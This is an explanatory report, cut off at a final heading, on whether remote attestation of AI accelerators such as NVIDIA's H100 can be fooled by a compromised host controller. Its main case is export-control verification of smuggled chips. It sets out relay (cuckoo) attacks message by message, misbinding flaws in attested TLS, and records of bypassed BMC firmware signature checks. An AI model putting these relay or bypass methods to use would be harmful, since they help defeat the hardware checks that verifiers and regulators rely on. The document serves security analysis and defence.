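# Whether Hardware Attestation Survives a Compromised Host Controller in AI Clusters

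## What attestation proves and what sits between the chip and the verifier

Attestation is a way for hardware to prove what it is to a remote verifier. The device signs a statement of its identity, settings and firmware (the low-level software built into it), and the verifier checks that statement before trusting the device. In AI data centres, a company can use attestation to check that the chips it rents are genuine before it loads a valuable model onto them, and a cloud provider can use it to catch counterfeit parts and outdated firmware. A government could, in principle, use it to check where the chips it restricts have gone.

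An AI chip sits in a server, often with seven others like it, and communicates with the outside world through the server's other processors and software. These are the host controllers: the operating system, the hypervisor that divides the server into virtual machines, the network card, and the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server board that handles power, firmware updates and monitoring. An attacker who reprograms one of them gains a position between the chip and the verifier, the party that checks the chip's signed statement and decides whether to trust the device. The verifier may then form a false belief about the machine even if the chip is sound and its signature is valid. Whether that happens depends first on what the chip signs.

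Attestation relies on a key pair. The device signs with a private key that stays inside it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. The Trusted Computing Group is an industry consortium that writes many of the standards in this area. Its article *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes how the vendor issues a certificate for the device's key, the device signs claims about itself, and the verifier compares those claims with a policy. The article adds that the verifier must grant or withhold something based on the result. If a failed check is only recorded in a log that nobody reads, it provides no protection.

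### One attestation, from challenge to verdict

NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip behind most large AI models), is a good example because outside researchers have studied its attestation in detail. NVIDIA publishes only an outline of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the rest by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip and comparing it with the company's patents. Some internal details are still inferred. For instance, an NVIDIA talk and the patents place attestation on different security processors, though both are inside the chip and the difference does not affect security.

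Attestation begins in the factory, where NVIDIA burns a secret device identity key into fuses in each GPU chip. The key is unique to that chip, nobody can change it, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate stating that the corresponding public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

The GPU signs attestation reports with a separate attestation key, not with its device identity key. When the GPU starts, code in read-only memory loads and checks the first piece of changeable firmware. The GPU then derives the attestation key pair from its fused secret and measurements of specific firmware. Each measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the firmware, so changing even one bit of the measured firmware changes the hash and therefore the attestation key. Finally, the device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation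 key, which links the two keys.

Suppose a customer rents a virtual machine with one H100 and runs a verifier inside it. The verifier first collects a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU (for the attestation key and the device identity key) and three from the NVIDIA driver, the software the machine uses to operate the GPU. Each certificate authenticates the one before it, and the last is NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier replaces the root it receives with its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false root with a false chain beneath it. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

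The verifier then challenges the GPU by generating a nonce, a random number never used before, and sending it with a request for a report. In the format that Intel (2026) documents for Trust Authority, its attestation service, the nonce is 32 bytes long, which allows 2^256 possible values, too many for anyone to prepare answers in advance. The GPU includes the nonce in its report and signs the whole report with the attestation key.

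The report contains 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the driver and VBIOS versions (the VBIOS is the firmware stored on the GPU board). Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023), in *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a talk by engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft, sorted the measured items into groups. They include:

- fuse settings, such as whether someone can switch on the chip's debugging functions;
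- the firmware stored on the board;
- the small programs that the driver loads onto the GPU's internal processors;
- the state of the chip's internal firewalls after start-up;
- settings that software changes while the GPU runs.

The verifier needs known values to check the hashes against, so NVIDIA publishes signed files of reference values, called Reference Integrity Manifests, for its driver and VBIOS versions. The verifier fetches the driver and VBIOS manifests that match the report, checks their signatures and compares each measurement with the permitted values. Any mismatch causes attestation to fail. If everything matches, the customer can set the GPU to its ready state and start work. Customers can instead send the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, makes the same comparison and returns a signed result.

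A pass shows that an attestation key certified by NVIDIA signed a newly generated number, called a nonce, and that the chip holding the key runs firmware NVIDIA recognises. This assumes that the key has never left the chip. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists what a result contains, has 31 entries for an individual GPU in version 3.0. They cover certificates, signatures, the nonce, firmware versions, the hardware model and a unique device identifier. The only entry about the GPU's surroundings is an optional list of its connections to NVSwitches, the chips that link GPUs to one another. No entry identifies the server, its BMC or the building.

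### Copyable identifiers and signed answers

A recent smuggling case shows why a verifier would want a signature. US prosecutors have charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers containing restricted NVIDIA chips to China. According to Fortune (2026), the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to stand in for the real ones. Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies, which later fooled an audit by the US Department of Commerce. One of the three, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro is not a defendant.

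The stickers worked because anyone who has read a serial number can repeat it. The same is true of an electronic serial number sent as unsigned text, which a program can copy more easily than a person can move a label. A serial number inside a signed report is stronger evidence, because only a holder of the chip's private key could have produced the signature.

A signed report can still be copied and reused. *Remote Attestation*, a literature review by Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), describes an attacker who requests a report from a healthy device, infects the device, and then hands over the old report whenever a verifier asks for a new one. The nonce prevents this because the old report contains an old nonce, so the verifier rejects it.

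A dummy server with no working GPU could not have answered such a challenge by itself, but it could have passed the challenge on to one of the real servers if the two had a network connection. This relay attack works because the nonce shows when the chip signed but not where it was.

### The components that carry the messages

In a real server, attestation messages between the verifier and the device pass through several other components, which differ in what they can do to them. Diagrams of attestation usually show only the verifier and the device.

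A challenge from a remote verifier arrives at the network card, which can read anything the two ends have not encrypted. The card can also drop, delay or redirect messages. Many data-centre network cards are computers in their own right, with their own firmware that an attacker could compromise. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes certificates for one such card, the BlueField-3. These certificates contain hashes of the card's firmware, so a verifier can attest the card as well as the GPU.

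From there the message passes to the host operating system and the hypervisor. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud note that in an ordinary server the hypervisor has full access to both the system's memory and the GPU's, so it can read the challenge, the report and the customer's data. The H100's confidential mode removes most of this access by encrypting the traffic between the GPU and a protected virtual machine. But the host keeps its administrative powers, and Gu and colleagues assume an adversary who can detach a GPU, reattach it, or reassign it from one protected virtual machine to another.

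NVIDIA's attestation does not check the GPU driver, even though the driver collects the certificates and the report. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user was surprised to find that verification still passed with a modified driver module loaded. According to the reply, the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. A customer who wants assurance about the driver itself has to get it from the attestation of the virtual machine in which the driver runs.

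The PCIe link, the standard connection for add-on hardware, runs between the processor and the GPU. Anyone who controls the host, or inserts a device into the connection, can observe and alter what crosses it. The host can also use the link to read the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested how much the host can see by reading the whole 16-megabyte register area four bytes at a time, about four million reads. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values. Because NVIDIA does not document the registers publicly, the researchers could not say whether the exposure matters.

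The BMC reaches the GPU over its own slow management connection, which bypasses the operating system. It can use this connection to write the setting that turns confidential mode on or off at the next reset. It could not hide that it had switched the mode off, because the GPU's signed report records the mode. In a data centre that gathers attestation evidence over its management network, the BMC may also carry the challenge to the GPU and the report back.

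None of these components holds the attestation key, so none can change a report without breaking its signature, but any component on a message's path can block it. Banks and colleagues observe that most protocols treat a device that fails to answer as compromised. That rule is expensive in an AI cluster. The Trusted Computing Group points out that some machines in any large installation will fail for innocent reasons, and that one bad attestation signal can condemn hardware worth millions. An attacker who suppresses reports can therefore hope that the verifier will treat the missing reports as a fault. These components can also forward messages, which is their normal function, and the verifier cannot tell from the signature on a valid answer how far the challenge travelled.

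### Two questions a verifier may ask

Whether forwarding does any harm depends on what the verifier wants to know.

A cloud customer, or a company that places its model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) on rented hardware, mainly wants to know whether its data is going to a genuine chip. If the customer encrypts the data so that only the chip that signed the attestation can decrypt it, the route hardly matters. A dishonest host controller can pass the messages through other machines, but those machines can't read the data.

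Export-control officials ask instead about placement, meaning whether a particular chip is in a particular machine. Inspectors under any future treaty that limited AI computing would ask the same. The Commerce Department's auditors needed to know whether a certain H100 was in the warehouse, not whether it was authentic. An authentic H100 in China, with its responses relayed through a server in the warehouse, would pass every check in the GPU's report, and the auditors would wrongly conclude that the chip was there.

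The division between the two groups is not exact. The Trusted Computing Group says that cloud operators want to know whether a device is in the expected data centre, and that customers check serial numbers to confirm that they got the machine they were promised. It also says that the customer's check works only if the operator has accurately reported which device should be running the workload. Relying on that report is reasonable when the operator is a supplier with a reputation to keep, but the report provides very little assurance when the operator is the suspect.

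Network addresses do not fill the gap. NVIDIA notes that its attestation service collects IP addresses along with each GPU's unique identity. But an IP address belongs to whichever machine contacted the service, and a host controller that forwards messages can influence which machine that is.

### Two attackers

The intruder controls only the server's software and firmware. It may have rewritten the operating system, the hypervisor, and the firmware of the BMC and network card, possibly from another continent, but it has no physical access to the hardware. The operator owns or runs the building. It can do everything the intruder can, and it can also open the servers, move GPUs between them, attach instruments to the wiring and take as long as it likes.

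Banks and colleagues divide adversaries more finely, into five classes. The intruder covers their remote and local classes. The operator adds the three physical classes, which range from measuring a device's emissions to extracting its secrets or altering its hardware. They found that attestation protocols typically exclude all three physical classes, on the grounds that a protocol cannot feasibly defend against them. Their review covered small connected devices, and the makers of data-centre chips go further. The threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for NVIDIA's confidential mode includes an adversary who pulls GPUs out of their slots, but excludes one who opens the chip package to probe the connections inside.

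A cloud customer often worries mostly about intruders and may trust the company that owns the data center. An export-control official cannot trust whoever holds the chips, because that is the party under inspection. Nothing in the published account of the Super Micro case suggests that anyone hacked a server. The defendants allegedly needed only their control of the warehouse, the machines and the labels.

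## How a controller passes off a genuine chip's identity as another machine's

Suppose a genuine chip, G, sits in machine M. A second machine, F, has no such chip, but the attacker wants a verifier to believe that it does. For example, F could be a dummy server in a warehouse, while M is a working server abroad. The attacker controls F's software and has reprogrammed one host controller in M, such as the BMC or the operating system, to accept requests from F and pass them to G. Nobody has tampered with G, and its private key has never left the chip.

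### The relay, message by message

1. The verifier generates a new nonce and sends it to F with a request for an attestation report.
2. F's software forwards the nonce over the network to the controller in M.
3. The controller sends the request to G over M's ordinary internal connections. To G, it looks the same as a request from M's own software.
4. G combines the nonce with its firmware measurements, signs both with its attestation key, and returns the report with its certificates.
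5. The controller sends the report and certificates to F.
6. F sends them to the verifier as its own.

The verifier's checks now all pass. The certificates chain to the manufacturer's root certificate because G is a genuine chip, and the manufacturer has had no reason to revoke them. The signature is valid because G made it. The nonce is the one the verifier just sent, and the measurements match the published reference values because G runs approved firmware. These results are all true of G, and the verifier's only error is to conclude that G is in F.

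The attack requires a network connection between the two machines and the ability to send G an attestation request. It does not require breaking any cryptography or opening a server. An intruder has to take over software on both machines, but an operator who runs both already has that control and can set up the forwarding with ordinary administrator access.

The relay can move an identity from one machine to another, but it can't create new identities. NVIDIA's attestation results include a unique device identifier, so a verifier that challenged both F and M and kept records would see G's identifier twice. This would catch someone who used one real chip's identity for a hundred dummies, but not a smuggler who has a real chip abroad for every dummy in the warehouse and lets the verifier contact only the dummies.

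### What the signature covers

The reason the checks pass is easier to see in symbols. Let n be the nonce, m the measurements, and sk_G and pk_G the chip's private and public attestation keys. G computes the signature

σ = Sign(sk_G, (n, m)).

The verifier accepts if four conditions hold:

- σ is a valid signature on (n, m) under pk_G;
- the certificates link pk_G to the manufacturer's root;
- n is the nonce the verifier just sent;
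- m is on the list of permitted measurements.

These conditions don't include M, F or the connection that carried the messages. The verifier would receive the same kind of evidence if G were in F, so it can't distinguish the two cases from this evidence alone. Meeting the conditions also doesn't prove that two pieces of evidence came from the same machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes this gap for an attacker who pairs a genuine report with another organisation's certificates.

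The nonce stops replay but not a live relay, because G signs the current nonce while the verifier waits. Forwarding adds some delay, which timing defences are meant to measure.

A designer can, for example, include in the signed data the public key of the channel that the verifier will use afterwards, so that G signs (n, m, pk_channel). If G, or protected software that the verifier has also attested, generated the key pair and keeps the private key secret, F can forward the encrypted traffic but cannot read it. But if the host can choose which public key goes into the report, F can submit its own, and G will sign the key for a channel that ends at F. Even with this channel binding, the verifier still has to establish who holds the private key.

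Another option is for G to include the machine's name in what it signs, (n, m, name). But G cannot determine on its own which server it is in, and if the host supplies the name, the controller in M can supply F's. The name helps only if it reaches the chip from a source the host cannot imitate. An IETF draft on use cases (the Internet Engineering Task Force writes many of the internet's standards) recommends binding the evidence to an identifier that the infrastructure provider assigns to the machine. That is useful to a customer who trusts the provider, but much less useful to an export-control official.

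*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a different defence against a similar attack, in which a malicious application presents evidence from a clean machine as its own. Two protected programs can derive the same secret key only if they run on the same machine and carry signatures from the same developer key. Evidence from another machine fails a check that uses this secret. But the design assumes that the Linux kernel is unaltered, so it offers no assurance against an intruder who has modified the kernel.

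### The cuckoo attack

In *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*, Parno (2008) described the relay for a security chip that predates AI chips, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records what a computer booted and signs the record. Previous work had assumed that the user already had the public key of her computer's TPM, and Parno asked how she would get it. The manufacturer's certificate shows that a key belongs to some TPM, but not which computer that TPM is in.

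In Parno's example, Alice wants to check her computer, which is infected with malware. The malware forwards her challenge to a TPM in a machine that the attacker owns, and that TPM attests to clean software. Alice concludes that her computer is safe and types in her secrets. Parno named this the cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

Parno assumed in Alice's favour that she has a simple trusted device, such as a USB fob, that can run the checks, and that someone she trusts (perhaps herself) can vouch that nobody has physically tampered with her computer. But his attacker is stronger than the one in the example with G. The attacker physically holds the remote TPM, and TPMs of that period only had to resist software attacks, so Parno assumed that the attacker could extract the TPM's key. The attacker could then read even data that Alice encrypts for the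 remote TPM.

Parno then wrote the problem as a set of logical rules. Most are hard to dispute: a TPM in a physically secure computer is trustworthy, a TPM in an insecure one is not, and a computer is trustworthy if and only if its TPM is. The weak rule is the sixth:

CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c).

Under the sixth rule, if computer c reports that it contains TPM t, then t is in c. Alice needs some rule like this because she has no other way to connect a TPM to a computer. Suppose t is the attacker's TPM, and the malware makes Alice's computer report that it contains t. By the sixth rule, t is in her computer. Since her computer is physically secure, both t and the computer are trustworthy. But t is also in the attacker's machine, which is not physically secure, so t is untrustworthy, and so is any computer that contains it. The rules therefore imply that Alice's computer is both trusted and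 untrusted, and she can't decide what to do.

Parno showed that disconnecting Alice's computer from the network is not enough, because an attacker who has extracted the TPM's key can copy it into the malware, which then imitates the TPM offline. Alice also can't start by removing the malware, since she is using attestation to find out whether there is any. Parno concluded that the sixth rule had to change and offered two replacements.

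Under the first replacement, the user accepts a TPM's location only if they reach the TPM through a secure hard-wired channel. Parno thought the strongest solution was a dedicated port leading directly to the TPM, but he doubted that manufacturers would add one. Existing ports such as USB don't provide a secure channel because software on the computer manages the traffic between the port and the TPM.

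The second replacement relies on a trusted person to state that the TPM with a known public key is in a particular computer. For example, the manufacturer could derive a short code from the key and print it on the computer's case, and the user could type it into her trusted device. Parno preferred this among the solutions that were practical to deploy. He also discussed a barcode version and pointed out that an attacker could replace or cover the barcode on a public computer. A certificate from a third party would remove the need for a label, but the third party would first have to find out which TPM was in which machine.

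### Misbinding and the right root of trust

*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (Sethi, Peltonen and Aura, 2019) connects the cuckoo attack to misbinding, a problem cryptographers knew from key exchange. In a misbinding attack, two honest parties agree on a secret key, but at least one of them is wrong about who the other is.

The basic example uses Diffie-Hellman key exchange. A sends a public value g^x, C sends g^y, and each can then compute the same secret, g^xy. A and C both sign the two public values. An attacker, B, sits between them and replaces A's name and signature with its own. A correctly identifies C as the other holder of the key, but C wrongly identifies B as the other holder. B never obtains the key, so the data stays secret. Later protocols fixed this by tying the names or signatures to the shared key, which B doesn't have.

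That fix relies on each side knowing which name to expect. Sethi and colleagues show that it fails when a user pairs two devices by hand, because the user identifies a device by touching or looking at it. Suppose the user wants to pair A with B, and B secretly forwards the authentication messages to C. A and C may agree on each other's names, but the user still thinks that A is paired with B. Sethi and colleagues implemented such attacks against Bluetooth and a protocol for adding devices to wireless networks. The warehouse auditor similarly means "the chip in this box", and a cryptographic name only helps if someone has reliably connected it to the box.

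In *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem*, De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik (2020) treat this connection as a separate problem, that of deciding whether a given public key came from the root of trust inside a given physical device. A root of trust is the component that the verifier assumes behaves correctly, such as a TPM or the security hardware in G. A secure protocol must accept a key from the right device with overwhelming probability and a key from any other device with only negligible probability. This is hard even though the verifier and the root of trust are both honest, because the root of trust has no information about which device it is in.

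An "evil twin" is a nearby device that intercepts the verifier's wireless messages and answers in place of the intended device. Connecting the verifier directly to the intended device by cable prevents this. A cable doesn't prevent a cuckoo attack, because the attacker has malware on the intended device itself, which receives the verifier's messages and forwards them to another machine.

Restricting the root of trust to challenges that arrive through a cable doesn't help, because the attacker can place a second machine next to the remote device, connect the two with a suitable cable, and relay the verifier's challenge through it. Parno's argument for a hard-wired channel still holds because his dedicated port leads directly to the security chip, whereas an ordinary cable ends at software that the attacker controls. An operator who can open the server could rewire even a dedicated port, but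 both papers exclude that kind of tampering with the device under test.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues conclude that another machine can repeat any challenge that a machine delivers. They therefore use a person's fingerprint as the challenge. The user touches a sensor wired directly to the root of trust, and an attacker would have to copy the fingerprint at the remote device in real time. They built a working prototype and also propose a version in which a root of trust that a user has already identified helps a remote verifier identify others. AI accelerators have no fingerprint sensors, but by the same reasoning, someone may have to be physically present at least once.

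### Why a known key does not locate the chip

Parno's second solution looks more practical for AI chips than it did for home computers. Each H100 has a permanent identity key, so the manufacturer could record which server each key belongs to before the server leaves the factory. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues note that a permanent key makes such a link last, whereas devices that use temporary keys for privacy must be identified again in every session.

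An accurate list works well against an intruder. If the list places G in M, the verifier can reject G's signature when it arrives in answer to a challenge sent to F. The intruder can't move G into F or change the factory's records. It also can't produce a signature with the key of the chip the list assigns to F, unless it controls a path to that chip too.

The operator can move the chip. Suppose the list correctly says that G left the factory in F. The operator takes G out, installs it in M in another country, and leaves F connected to the network. When the verifier challenges F, the relay returns a valid signature from G, the chip on the list. The verifier can use the known key to confirm that G signed, but the list records only where G used to be. The same attack works if the operator moves the whole server and leaves a dummy at its old address.

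In Parno's example, Alice could use a known key to locate her TPM because someone she trusted also vouched for the computer's physical state. Without such a person, the verifier needs new evidence of the chip's location each time it checks.

### Relays inside the TLS handshake

In 2026, researchers found that several products designed to protect data from the cloud provider were vulnerable to relay attacks. These products carry attestation over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. In the handshake that opens a TLS connection, the client and server exchange Diffie-Hellman values, and the server normally identifies itself with a certificate and a signature. In attested TLS, the client also checks evidence about the server's hardware and software.

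Some designs send attestation evidence in place of the server's usual certificate. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) examined two of them, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard, in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*. In these designs, the client can tell that it has reached a server with approved software but not which server, so an attacker can divert the connection to a different machine.

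Keeping the usual certificate check would address diversion, but it does not prevent relays. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) started from a model with diversion already fixed. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven values that a server could include in its evidence to tie that evidence to the connection. The property they tested, a precise form of "no misbinding", is that if the client accepts evidence on a connection with secret x, and the server produced that evidence on a connection with secret y, then x must equal y.

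They tested the property for three secrets, which TLS computes one after another. Level 1 is the Diffie-Hellman secret g^xy, level 2 is a key that encrypts part of the handshake, and level 3 is the key that encrypts the client's actual data. A binding at one level implies a binding at every lower level. In the results below, the "early exporter" is a value that both sides compute from the client's opening message.

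| Value included in the evidence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Client's attestation nonce | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Server's public key | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Early exporter | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | Holds | Fails | Fails |
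| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| The researchers' own proposal | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The attacker in this model needs no physical access, but some attacks require more than others. Sardar (2026) outlined two in the talk *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*. When the evidence contains only the client's TLS nonce, the attacker forwards the nonce to a genuine machine and returns that machine's evidence, as F does with G. When the evidence contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, which the server generates for temporary use. Software flaws could leak that key, or the system might give it to another component at runtime.

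This second requirement matters to how serious the result is. A protected virtual machine is supposed to keep that key secret, and the formal analysis doesn't show that anyone can extract it from a particular product. In the newest version of their draft, Sardar and colleagues argue that poor random numbers could also make the key predictable. They cite a fault in some AMD processors that could return insufficiently random values while signalling success, but acknowledge that this doesn't establish a break in any specific attested-TLS product. They also note that AMD's firmware signs the value the virtual machine supplies without interpreting it. A valid report therefore can't show that the virtual machine is the only holder of the private key.

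The flaw affected Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in protected virtual machines. Its public vulnerability entry, CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware and rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10. According to Sardar, Meta's private AI processing system was also vulnerable, even though the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed it. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, an article from the confidential-computing company Anjuna, Van Lare (2026) objects to headlines that declared confidential computing broken. He argues that the flaw is in how these products tie attestation to a connection, not in the hardware root of trust. His argument is consistent with the formal results, though Anjuna also says its own product already has the fix.

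Researchers still disagree about how strong the binding has to be. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic report that Cocos AI has moved to a level 2 binding, and they consider the original vulnerability fixed. Sardar argues that level 2 is insufficient because its key protects only a handshake message, while the client's secrets are encrypted with the level 3 key. Level 3 is hard to reach during the handshake because its key depends on the handshake messages up to the server's last one, and the server has to send its evidence before then.

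Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake instead, when both sides already have the level 3 key. They believe this can achieve a level 3 binding, and Sardar's talk lists no known attacks on it, but neither source gives a proof. Privasys, one of the vendors, switched to this approach in September 2026. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, propose another system, which attests that the server's Diffie-Hellman value originated inside the protected virtual machine and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds.

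None of these repairs shows where G is, because F can forward a securely bound connection to M without being able to read it.

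## Whether a rewritten controller can be detected

The relay depends on a controller in M that passes F's requests to G, so one possible defence is to check the controllers' firmware as well as the chip's. The BMC is the hardest to check because it runs independently of the operating system, so security software on the host can't easily inspect it.

### Signature checks at update and at boot

Server makers protect BMC firmware mainly with signatures. When an administrator uploads a new firmware image, the BMC computes a hash of the image and checks the vendor's signature before installing it. On the Supermicro servers that the security firm Binarly studied, the BMC takes the public key for this check from the firmware it is already running (Ivanov, 2025, *Broken Trust*). The check is therefore reliable only if the current firmware has not been tampered with, and an attacker who controls that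 firmware may be able to skip the check.

A check at boot can start from code in read-only memory, which is more reliable. NVIDIA burns a hash of its public key into fuses on its BlueField network cards. The read-only code compares the stored public key with that hash, then uses the key to check the first piece of changeable firmware. Each piece then checks the next before handing over control. An attacker who overwrites the stored firmware can't get past this check without a valid signature.

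Old firmware still has a valid signature, even if it contains a flaw that the vendor has since fixed. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs for data centres, therefore requires components to have a way to revoke previously signed firmware. A common method is a ratchet, a number in permanent memory that can only increase. The device refuses to load any firmware version below that number.

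The ratchet only helps if someone raises it. If version 8 fixes a flaw in version 7, a device that has installed version 8 but left its ratchet at 7 will still accept the flawed version. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, recommends that devices include the ratchet value in their attestation reports, so a verifier can confirm that the old version no longer works.

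All these checks happen inside the server, so a remote verifier can benefit from them only if it gets a report from a component it has reason to trust.

### How NVIDIA measures the BMC

A BMC that measured its own firmware would provide weak evidence, since malicious firmware could report the hash of the clean version. NVIDIA therefore puts a separate security chip, an external root of trust, beside the component it protects. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes this arrangement for GB200 switch trays, which hold the NVSwitches. On each tray, separate roots of trust cover the BMC, a reprogrammable chip, the host processor's start-up firmware and the two NVSwitches. A TPM also signs a record of what the host processor booted.

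To check the BMC, a verifier goes through these steps:

1. The verifier generates a nonce and sends it to the BMC with a request for measurements.
2. The BMC passes the request to its root of trust over SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), the standard by which server components authenticate one another and report measurements.
3. The root of trust signs the nonce and the measurements with a private key that only it can use.
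4. The BMC collects the signed result, and the verifier downloads it.
5. The verifier checks the result against NVIDIA's certificates and reference values, as it does for a GPU.

The report has 64 numbered entries, though many are unused. NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* lists entries for hashes of the root of trust's own firmware, both stored copies of the BMC's firmware, and the firmware the BMC actually booted. Other entries cover the rollback and key-revocation fuses, the kind of evidence Petrie asked for. The report also counts how many times anyone has installed a debug token, a file that unlocks debugging functions, and removing the token does not erase the count.

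An uncompromised BMC can briefly fail the comparison after an update, because the reference values are for firmware and backup copies with matching hashes. The root of trust takes a few minutes to copy the new firmware over the old backup, and the hashes may differ until it finishes.

The verifier still has to trust the root of trust, which reports the hash of its own firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that malicious firmware could hide itself from this kind of self-report. It suggests that inspectors may need to take some chips apart and scan the memory that holds the first firmware to run. The verifier must also trust NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)*, the certificates lead to an NVIDIA root certificate, and the chips don't support attestation certificates from anyone else. Most cloud customers would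 accept that, but a government that suspects the manufacturer might not.

### The record of BMC compromise

Researchers have repeatedly broken into BMCs, including by getting past the signature checks. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how NVIDIA's security researchers reviewed a BMC firmware package common in data-centre servers, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. From the BMC, they gained access to the host operating system without credentials and could disable Secure Boot, the host's own signature check at start-up. The firmware's vendor, American Megatrends (AMI), worked with them on fixes.

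The same NVIDIA team found a flaw in how Supermicro's BMCs validated new firmware. They used information inside the uploaded image to decide which parts the signature had to cover, so an altered image could pass. Supermicro released a patch in January 2025. Binarly then bypassed the patch and found a similar flaw on other Supermicro boards, which it disclosed that September. Binarly also bypassed Supermicro's fixes for both problems, and Supermicro released new patches in January 2026.

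An attacker needs administrator access to the BMC to exploit these flaws directly. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) describes how an attacker could instead trick an administrator into installing the altered image, and would then control the BMC even after it restarts. Supermicro said in its bulletin on the last two flaws that it was not aware of any malicious use of them.

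On one board that Binarly tested, the boot check that should have caught the altered firmware covered only the bootloader, the small program that starts first, so the BMC went on to run a modified operating-system kernel. Ivanov also found that he could install older firmware on this board, although Supermicro's *Security Features Descriptions* lists rollback prevention as part of its root of trust. A verifier therefore learns little from the term "root of trust" unless the vendor also specifies which firmware it checks.

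In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) reviewed the latest patches and concluded that they fix the validation flaws and block downgrades. But he noted that Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys, and that on one board the new checks run inside the BMC's own operating system, where an attacker with full control of the BMC might be able to bypass them.

Attackers have also exploited a BMC flaw outside the laboratory. In June 2025, CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added a flaw in AMI's BMC software to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. It was the first BMC vulnerability in the catalogue, according to *A Historic First* by Eclypsium, the security company that discovered the flaw. The flaw lets an attacker bypass the login remotely and gain full administrative access, which is enough to alter the BMC's firmware. CISA's alert is evidence that attackers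 reach BMCs, but it does not describe the attacks or show that anyone has used a BMC to relay attestation.

Cloud customers also have to consider intrusion by a previous tenant. Eclypsium showed in 2019 that malicious BMC firmware on a rented server could survive after the server passed to another customer.

An attacker who compromises the BMC in an AI server can also compromise other controllers, such as the separate management controller on NVIDIA's GPU boards. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government vulnerability database, describes a flaw on boards with eight Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) that could let a BMC administrator gain administrator access to the GPU board's controller. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes the same kind of flaw on the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems.

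### What measurement adds

Measuring the firmware with a separate chip would help against attacks like those on Supermicro's update check, where the BMC accepted an altered image because its own validation was faulty. An external root of trust that hashed the whole image would have produced a different value from the expected one, and a remote verifier would have detected the mismatch.

The root of trust would be less useful against an attacker who never changes the stored firmware. One exploit in NVIDIA's review injected code into a running BMC program during a login attempt, before the attacker had supplied a valid password. Such code exists only in memory, so it does not change the hash of the stored image. The attacker may lose control when the BMC restarts, but may be able to regain it by using the same flaw again.

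The evidence also has to leave the server, and on the switch tray it passes through the BMC it describes. NVIDIA notes that the BMC gathers the measurements internally, in a step the external verifier can't see. Like any other component on the path, a rewritten BMC can block the report but can't forge it.

A rewritten BMC can also relay a report from a clean tray. Suppose tray T has a rewritten BMC and tray H has a clean one. When the verifier challenges T, T's BMC forwards the nonce to H, whose root of trust correctly reports that H's BMC is clean. T then returns this report as its own. The reference values don't expose the substitution because they are the same for every tray with the same firmware release. NVIDIA leaves serial numbers out of them and tells verifiers to ignore any entry that has no reference value, so the comparison doesn't cover serial numbers.

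A record of which root-of-trust key belongs to which tray closes this gap against an intruder, as a similar record does for GPU keys. With that record, T's own root of trust has to sign the answer, and it would report the altered firmware. The verifier has to check the key against the record separately, because NVIDIA's reference values don't cover it.

NVIDIA's command-line tool for the switch tray makes the nonce optional, and if the user leaves it out, the BMC generates one. A rewritten BMC could then choose a nonce for which it already has an old, clean report. Protection against replay therefore depends on the verifier always supplying its own nonce.

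Some proposals avoid sending evidence through the BMC by adding a guarantee processor, a secure processor that enforces rules without relying on the host.

### The gap between checks

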